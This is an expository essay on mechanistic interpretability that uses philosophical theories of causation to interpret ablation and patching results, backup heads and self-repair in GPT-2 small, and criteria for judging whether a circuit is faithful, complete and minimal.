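Researchers can vary a component and see whether the output varies to match, instead of looking for the perfect way to remove it. Lewis made a similar change to his theory of causation. In *Causation as Influence* (2004, lightly revised from a 2000 paper), he imagines someone who comes across a complicated machine and wants to know which parts are connected, so they wiggle one part after another and watch what else wiggles.

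His earlier theory required deciding what counts as the cause not occurring, which people never do precisely. To avoid this, he considered *alterations* of an event. These are either slightly different ways the event could have gone or very similar events that could have taken its place, and it doesn't matter which.

Let $C_1, C_2, \ldots$ be a substantial range of alterations of C, none too distant from what actually happened. C influences a distinct event E if there are alterations of E, at least some of them different from one another, such that

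$$C_1 \;\Box\!\!\rightarrow\; E_1, \qquad C_2 \;\Box\!\!\rightarrow\; E_2, \qquad \ldots$$

C causes E if a chain of influence leads from C to E. This definition is useful for networks because zero, the average and the optimal constant all count as alterations of the component, so nobody has to decide which of them represents its true absence.

Varying a component can also reveal causes that removing it misses. In one of Lewis's examples, a sergeant and a major both shout "Advance!", and the soldiers, who obey the higher rank, advance. They would still have advanced if either officer had kept quiet, so silencing the officers one at a time would suggest that neither mattered. A different order from the sergeant would also have changed nothing, but if the major had shouted "Take cover!", the soldiers would have taken cover, which shows that the major's order mattered.

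Boddie's dinner is still a problem, because almost everything influences everything else a little. Lewis replies that we can usually ignore tiny differences, and that comparing how much difference each candidate makes is often enough. Researchers studying transformers have to do much the same, because most early components have some small effect on every later logit.

Lewis's theory does not support the claim that parts cause their wholes, because it requires cause and effect to be distinct. A whole can still vary in step with its part. If Kim had written "nn" instead of "rr", he would have written "Lanny" instead of "Larry". A perfect match between a component's values and the output's is therefore equally compatible with constitution and causation.

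### A dial and a switch

Woodward developed the idea of influence into what he calls specificity. A cause is specific to the extent that its different values produce different values of the effect, ideally one for one. A radio's power switch and its tuning dial both affect what a listener hears, but the switch only determines whether there is any sound, while the dial selects among many programmes. Woodward counts both as causes, but the dial gives more control.

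The small network has a dial and a switch too. In the following runs, x is 1 throughout.

| Setting | Y |
|---|---|
| A = 2 | 3 |
| A = 4 | 5 |
| A = 6 | 7 |
| Power on | 3 |
| Power off | no output |

Ablation makes the power supply look more important than A, because cutting the power leaves no output, while setting A to zero still leaves Y at 1. Patching makes A look more important. A researcher can take the values 4 and 6 for A from the runs with x = 2 and x = 3, and patching in either value changes Y by as much as it changes A. The power is on in every run, so copying its state from another run changes nothing.

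Patching massive activations from one prompt into another probably wouldn't change the model's answer, because they vary by only about 5% between inputs in Llama 2 7B, and replacing them with their average has almost no effect.

A single patch can't establish specificity, because it compares only two values. Researchers need to patch from many inputs and predict the result of each patch, and interchange intervention accuracy scores those predictions. They also need an output detailed enough to distinguish the values, since all three values of A in the table give the answer "yes".

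The choice of inputs matters just as much, because patching can't detect what all the prompts have in common. Whether something is a background condition therefore depends partly on what the researcher lets vary. Oxygen is a background condition for forest fires, but in a laboratory where its concentration changes between experiments, it may explain which samples burn.

An effect can be gradual without being specific in the way that interests interpretability researchers. Yu and colleagues multiplied super weights by factors from 0 to 3 and found that making them somewhat larger than normal slightly improved accuracy. The size of a super weight evidently matters as well as its presence, but changing it affects how well the model performs in general, with no sign that a particular size corresponds to a particular answer.

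### From relevance to role

Hu and colleagues draw a similar distinction between causal relevance and causal role. Ablating the power supply shows that it is relevant, but not what it does.

The distinction is one of several principles in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. The most basic is that every result depends on how researchers measured it, as the comparison of replacement values illustrates. The others are to treat the choice of unit, such as a neuron or a head, as a hypothesis, to check that the network uses the information researchers find in it, to work out how the components' roles fit together, and to see what stays the same across conditions and training runs. Later findings can overturn earlier ones. If the same algorithm keeps appearing in different heads, for instance, the individual head may have been the wrong unit to study.

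To identify a component's role, Hu and colleagues recommend stating the proposed operation in advance and deriving predictions that other accounts don't share. These include which later quantities should change, how they should change, and which should stay roughly the same. If A supplies twice the input, raising A by 2 should raise Y by 2 and leave B unchanged. If A only keeps the calculation running, raising it should have no effect.

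The same approach works for attention heads. Suppose researchers think that a head in GPT-2 small passes on the name of the person who receives the apple. Ablating it might make the model answer "the" instead of "John", but that could happen for many reasons. A better test is to patch in the head's activations from prompts about Alice, Tom and Priya in turn. If the researchers are right, the model should give the matching name each time, and its sentences should remain grammatical.

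## Backups, self-repair and causes that are sets of components

Sometimes a researcher ablates a component that looks important and the output hardly changes. Either the component did very little, or something else made up for its absence. Adding a third component to the small network shows how the second can happen:

$$C = \max(0,\; 2x - A), \qquad Y = A + B + C$$

If A is less than 2x, C supplies the difference. A normally equals 2x, so C is normally zero. Here are four runs with x = 1.

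| Intervention | A | B | C | Y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | yes |
| Ablate A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | yes |
| Ablate C | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | yes |
| Ablate A and C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |

A supplied 2 of the 3 on the normal run, so it would be odd to say that A had nothing to do with the result, even though neither A nor C matters if judged by single ablations.

One can describe the last row as removing both components, which suggests that the cause is the pair. One can also describe it as removing A while holding C at its normal value, which happens to be zero, and this suggests that the cause is A.

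### Whether A was a cause all along

*Overdetermining Causes* (Schaffer 2003) takes its terms for such cases from Lewis. Causation is *redundant* when several distinct events occur and each would have caused the effect without the others. It is *preemption* if only one of the events causes the effect and the others are backups, and *overdetermination* if they all have an equal claim to be causes. Since C does nothing on the normal run, the new network looks like a case of preemption.

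*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) applies these ideas to neural networks and concludes that ablation methods probably miss many causes. It describes preemption as a case in which ablation finds the main cause but finds the backup only after the main cause has been removed. This is correct if the backup is imperfect, but if it is perfect, like C, ablating either one alone has no effect, so ablating them one at a time misses both.

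Under Lewis's 1973 theory, A can be a cause of Y if there is a step between them. Suppose the network copies A into a variable D and computes Y = D + B + C, while C still reads A directly. Overwriting D with zero leaves A at 2, so C stays at zero and Y falls to 1. Y therefore depends on D, which depends on A, and this chain makes A a cause of Y. Without D there is no such chain, and it is hard to believe that copying a number determines whether A causes Y.

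In a transformer, the residual stream usually provides the extra step. A head's contribution stays in the stream after the head has run, and a researcher can delete it after the last backup has run too, when nothing is left to respond. (Lewis wasn't discussing transformers, but this is the situation his chains were meant for.)

His later theory, on which a cause is something whose alterations alter the effect, doesn't need the copy. C can make up a shortfall in A but can't cancel an excess, so changing A to 4 makes Y 5, and changing it to 6 makes Y 7. A researcher who patches from larger inputs will therefore see that A affects Y, while one who patches from x = 0 won't. But overwriting C with 2 also makes Y 5, so C influences Y too, and influence alone doesn't show which of the two produced Y's original value.

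Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed another approach, in which we write the causal relations as equations and can hold some variables fixed while changing another. If we hold C at its actual value of zero and set A to zero, the answer becomes "no", so A was a cause of the "yes". C wasn't a cause, because it was already at zero and raising it can only increase Y.

Without A, C would not have stayed at zero, but holding it there shows what A contributed to the run that took place (A's direct effect). Letting C respond shows what would have happened without A (A's total effect). Dyrkolbotn (2017) criticizes this approach in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, defining both kinds of redundancy with equations of this sort and arguing that the two main theories in the tradition violate a constraint that any such theory should meet.

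### Two causes that are each enough

In the original network, without C, the answer is overdetermined when x = 2. A is then 4, B is 2 and Y is 6, although a "yes" requires a Y of only 2. Ablating either component alone leaves the answer at "yes", and ablating both makes it "no".

With B held at its actual value, removing A doesn't change the answer, because B is enough for a "yes" without A. Removing A changes the answer only if B is held at zero, a value it didn't have. So whether A counts as a cause on the Halpern–Pearl approach depends on whether one may hold B at zero.

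Schaffer calls the view that A and B each caused the answer *individualism*, and the view that only the pair caused it *collectivism*. He reports that in 1986 Lewis found intuitions about such cases unclear and chose collectivism for theoretical reasons. Schaffer gives four arguments for individualism, using the example of two vandals whose rocks hit a window at the same moment.

His first argument is that each throw does everything we expect of a cause. Anyone who sees one rock on its way can predict that the window will break, each throw explains the breakage, and a court wouldn't excuse one vandal because another also threw a rock. Each throw also gives some control, since throwing one rock harder would make the window break more violently. Component A does fairly well by these standards too. Since B is never negative when A is positive, knowing that A is 4 is enough to predict a "yes".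 Patching in A's value from x = −2 makes Y equal −4 + 2 = −2, which is a "no", so A gives some control over the answer even though removing it doesn't change the answer.

The second argument is that an unbroken process leads from each throw to the window, whereas something interrupts the process from a preempted backup. Schaffer adds conditions to keep this argument from counting too many things as causes, including Lewis's requirement that causes be distinct from their effects.

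The third is a dilemma for collectivists. If neither rock individually causes anything, the pair's power to break the window comes from nowhere. If each rock causes part of the breakage, then each part was already enough to break the window, and it's hard to see why each rock isn't a cause. Last, Schaffer points out that descriptions affect intuitions, since people think of nine riflemen individually but of one firing squad collectively. An individualist can explain this, because naming a group makes the group the topic. The same may happen when interpretability researchers give several heads one name and start to talk about them as a single cause.

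Hugh Mellor objected that an overdetermining cause doesn't make its effect more probable, because the other cause has already made it certain. Schaffer replied that a preempting cause needn't make its effect more probable either, and nobody denies that preempting causes are causes. Schaffer's reply seems right, but collectivism suits someone who only wants to stop the "yes", since that person has to remove both components.

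The two views are also partly compatible. Schaffer thinks the pair is a cause as well, and he says this doesn't add a third redundant cause, because the pair isn't distinct from its members. So "this head caused the answer" and "this circuit caused the answer" can both be true. By Lewis's rule, though, the head doesn't cause the circuit's activity, because the head's activity is part of the circuit's.

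### Stand-ins in GPT-2 small

The best-known backups in a language model belong to the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, which Kevin Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. The circuit completes sentences like the one about Mary, John and the apple, in which the model has to name the recipient. Three attention heads, the *name-movers*, help write the right name to the output, and eight more are backup name-movers.

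In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how far the logit for the right name exceeded the logit for the wrong one. Ablating all three name-movers reduced this margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name-movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from ablating them separately.

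They then ablated the name-movers while freezing the backups at their normal outputs, the same method as holding C at zero. This caused a further loss of 0.57, making the total about three times the loss from ablation alone. The name-movers were therefore causes of the answer, and the backups had masked much of their effect.

The backups seem to respond to the loss of the three name-mover heads in particular, not just to damage. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that did similar damage at a similar depth, and kept the 16 closest matches. To find backups, they scored each remaining head by how much more its ablation mattered after the first three were ablated. When the first three were the name-movers, a backup outscored a non-backup head about 94% of the time. With the matched sets, this fell to 40%, a little worse than chance.

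They also prove that no test of single components on the intact model can always find backups. For example, on every ordinary input of zero or more, C has the same activation as a useless component that is zero on every run. Ablating either one changes nothing, so they can be distinguished only by removing A.

The evidence outside this circuit is weaker. The rank correlation between the score and each head's repair was positive in eleven of twelve further tests, but it averaged only 0.12.

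### Waking up or letting go

Tom McGrath and colleagues called compensation between layers the *Hydra effect*, after the monster that regrew its heads. When they ablated an attention layer in Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind language model, later layers behaved differently, which partly offset the effect of the ablation. Late MLPs in that model tend to suppress the most likely token, so they can compensate by suppressing it less.

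Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda later carried out a study of self-repair that *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) calls the most systematic. They attributed part of self-repair to the rescaling in layer normalisation, and part to a few late neurons that normally oppose an earlier head and do so less when it is removed. The amount of self-repair varied between inputs, and they concluded that it was noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

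Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does have one, and that "repair" is the wrong word for it. Suppose the small network had a component W = −A/2 instead of C, with Y = A + B + W. When x = 1, W is −1 and Y is 2. Ablating A removes a contribution of 2, but Y falls only to 1, because W becomes zero. This can look like repair, but W cancels half of A on every run, so ablating A also removes the cancellation. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a *counterweight*.

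An all-or-nothing ablation can't distinguish a counterweight from a backup that switches on, so they changed the earlier component by degrees. A backup should stay put until the loss reaches some threshold, whereas a counterweight's response should form a straight line. The task was to judge statements true or false, using pairs of statements that differed in a single detail. In each of four models, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons in steps from their normal values to their values on the opposite statement, and measured the contribution of each later component:

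$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 on the normal run and −1 after a complete swap, $\text{own}_r$ is what component $r$ contributes regardless of the signal, and $\gamma_r$ is the component's slope. A component with a negative slope works against the signal.

Of 81 later directions that the neurons could affect, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to the responses at three values of $\lambda$ predicted the responses at values in between, with a median error of 9% of the response range. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation checked. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten testable IOI heads fitted the pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

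This is good evidence that much apparent self-repair is opposition that was already there, but it doesn't show that all of it is. Outside GPT-2, the experiments covered only one task and one output token, and the researchers had picked directions whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth. Three of the ten IOI heads didn't fit this pattern, and tests at intermediate doses can't rule out a gentle curve.

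Self-repair may well involve both backup heads that step in and suppressing heads that suppress less. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. The backups' response grew, while copy suppression, in which certain heads lower the score of a token the model is already about to predict, dropped almost to nothing. Cutting only the direct path from the retrieval heads to the later ones still reduced copy suppression, but it didn't trigger the backups.

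A small ablation effect means different things in these two cases. With a counterweight, Y depends on A, so there is no preemption, and a fall of 1 correctly measures the overall difference A makes, even on a normal run. With a true backup, A is a cause of Y even though ablating it has little effect. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* treats backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption, which is premature if most of these heads are counterweights.

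Ablating a component can have a small effect even when no other component responds to the ablation. In the original network with x = 1, ablating B left the answer at "yes", although a patch to B could change it. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* reports a similar disagreement between patching and ablation in a small trained network. Patching a single MLP flipped 85% of decisions, but with the weights feeding that MLP ablated, the network still answered 57% of the relevant inputs correctly.

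### Songbirds, mice and permanent damage

Self-repair in a network happens within one run, without any learning, but recovery in animals can be different. Zebra finches, for example, regain their song after permanent damage to a brain region, even though suddenly silencing that region disrupts the song. The region would therefore seem indispensable if researchers only silenced it, or irrelevant if they only tested the birds long after the damage.

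In a neural network, removing a component temporarily must have the same effect as removing it permanently. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* proves that overwriting part of a component's activation during a run has exactly the same effect on that run as editing that part out of the component's output weights. In five trained networks, the largest difference between the two methods was less than a hundred-thousandth of a logit. A network could behave like the finch only if someone trained it further after the damage.

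*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* describes a mouse experiment that is a closer match. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, a motor area on both sides of its brain shows preparatory activity. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to normal, but when they silenced both, the activity didn't recover before the mouse had to move. As with A and C, the redundancy showed up only when the researchers intervened on both. However, the mouse's intact side restored the activity of the silenced side, whereas C replaces A's contribution and leaves A at zero.

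### Faithful, complete and minimal

If single ablations can't reliably find causes, researchers need standards for judging whole sets of components. Wang and colleagues used three such standards for the IOI circuit. Let $M$ be the set of all components, $G$ the proposed circuit, and $F(S)$ the score when the researcher keeps the set $S$ and ablates everything else.

- *Faithfulness*: the circuit does as well as the full model, so $F(G) \approx F(M)$.
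- *Completeness*: removing any subset $K$ of the circuit has the same result in the circuit as in the full model, so $F(G \setminus K) \approx F(M \setminus K)$.
- *Minimality*: every member matters in some circumstances. For each member $v$, there is some $K$ such that removing $v$ as well as $K$ makes a considerable difference to the circuit's score.

In the network with the backup, let the score be Y when x = 1. The set {A, B} is faithful, because Y is still 3 when C is removed. But it isn't complete, because removing A from this circuit leaves Y at 1, whereas removing A from the full network leaves Y at 3. The set {A, B, C} is complete. It is also minimal by this definition, because removing C changes Y once A is gone. The smallest faithful set would leave out either A or C.

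Completeness is therefore the criterion that detects backups, but checking it takes a lot of computation, because a circuit of 20 heads has more than a million subsets. Gong and colleagues tested only the removal of the three name-movers, and measured the gap between its effects on the circuit and on the full model.

| Heads in the circuit | Gap |
|---|---|
| Circuit without the backups | 0.47 |
| Documented circuit | 0.30 |
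| Circuit without the backups, plus eight heads whose effects grew most | 0.24 |
| Circuit without the backups, plus eight heads with the largest effects after the removal | 0.18 |
| Circuit without the backups, plus eight random heads | 0.50 |

The fourth row has the smallest gap, but its heads match the known backups less well. Knocking them out along with the name-movers also disturbed the model more on unrelated text. A good score on one test of completeness doesn't establish that the circuit contains the right heads.

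### More than one circuit for one behaviour

The small network already has two faithful circuits, {A, B} and {B, C}. If the researcher keeps only B and C, then A is zero, C becomes 2, and Y is still 3. Keeping B and C preserves Y for every x of zero or more. The 2 comes from A in the first circuit and from C in the second. The faithfulness score can't show which one supplies it in the normal run, but a recording of that run can, because C is zero there. If the score is based on the network's answer instead of Y, then when x = 1, A alone is enough, and so is C alone.

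Removing everything outside a circuit puts the network in a new state, in which components that were idle may produce the behaviour. A faithful circuit is therefore a set of components that *can* produce the behaviour, but it might not be the set that normally does.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which someone invents a separate component for every training example, designed to give the network's output on that example when all the other components are absent. Each explanation would be tiny and perfectly accurate, but the collection would be a lookup table that revealed nothing about how the network works.

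### Removable in any combination

The proposed remedy is a stricter test. The output must survive the removal of any combination of the unimportant components, including partial removals, and not only the removal of all of them at once. The lookup table fails this test because leaving in a few of the other made-up components would interfere with the right one.

The stricter test also detects components that cancel each other out. If P adds 5 to an output and Q subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, and a researcher who only removes them together will think neither matters. Removing either one alone changes the output by 5, so the stricter test counts both as important.

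Bushnaq and colleagues work with weights instead of activations. They divide each weight matrix into simple pieces that add up to the original matrix, apart from a small remainder. A second network learns to predict which pieces matter at each point in a text. During training, they remove random combinations of the pieces predicted not to matter, and also search for the combination whose removal does the most harm. In a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about 10,000 pieces were in use, and on average 205 mattered at any one position.

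If the identified pieces fully passed the test, explanations could be combined. A network containing both the pieces that matter for one sentence and those that matter for another would handle both sentences. The identified pieces don't fully pass. The table shows the divergence between the damaged and the original model's predictions (zero means no difference) after increasingly long searches for a harmful combination of supposedly unimportant pieces.

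| Search steps | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Bushnaq and colleagues would like better results but don't think they should aim for perfection, because a determined search can add up many tiny influences from parts of the network that do almost nothing. They would still want to call those parts unimportant. They suggest asking whether the pieces survive the removals people are likely to make in practice, but say they don't know exactly how much is enough.

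Even passing the test perfectly wouldn't settle every case of redundancy. In the backup network with x = 1, Y stays 3 without C as long as A and B remain, and without A as long as B and C remain. The test allows either A or C to be called unimportant, but not both, so it doesn't determine which one to keep.

### From a set to its members

The methods support different claims about a set and about what is in it.

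| Result | Claim about the set | Claim about a member |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating one component changes the output | None | The output depends on it |
| Ablating one component changes the output only when others stay frozen | Some of the others compensate | It contributed on the normal run |
| Ablating the whole set changes the output | The output depends on the set | None, since some members may be idle |
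| The set reproduces the behaviour alone | It is enough | None, for the same reason |
| The set responds to removals as the full model does | It includes the relevant backups, for the removals tested | Its effect in the circuit matches its effect in the model |
| Everything outside the set is removable in any combination | Nothing outside it is needed or gets in the way | None, unless no smaller set passes |

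Inferring a set's effect from the effect of a smaller set inside it is also risky. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* concerns networks that treat an input in one of two ways, depending on a condition. Before ablation, the network's score is positive for inputs it should treat the first way and negative for inputs it should treat the second way. *Conditional collapse* means that after an ablation the network treats both kinds of input alike. In the ideal case, the ablated components account for the entire difference between the scores of two matched inputs, and removing them shifts the two scores by equal and opposite amounts. Both scores then become the average of the original two. If the scores were 5 and −3, both become 1, and the network treats every such input the first way.

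The tests used small transformers that look up a value in a list of pairs. One marker means that the network should look up the symbol shown, and a second means that it should unscramble the symbol before looking it up. In one network, removing a single attention head made the network unscramble symbols when it shouldn't on 93% of inputs with the first marker, while it still got 96% right with the second. Removing both that head and the MLP in its layer had the opposite effect. The network looked up scrambled symbols without unscrambling them 98% of the time, and almost never made a mistake with the first marker.

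According to the theory, two sets that both meet the ideal conditions can't produce opposite collapses, so at least one of these sets didn't meet them. It was probably the larger set, because removing it shifted the two scores very asymmetrically. The theory's predictions tended to be less accurate when the ablated components interacted more strongly. Across 39 ablations, the rank correlation between interaction and accuracy was −0.83. A cutoff that cleanly separated good predictions from bad in the first 14 ablations failed on the other 25.

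A researcher who had ablated only the head would have concluded that it helps the network read symbols at face value. That is true while the MLP is working, but the researcher could not have inferred from it that removing the MLP as well would leave the network reading *every* symbol at face value. A description of the head's role therefore has to include what the other components are doing.
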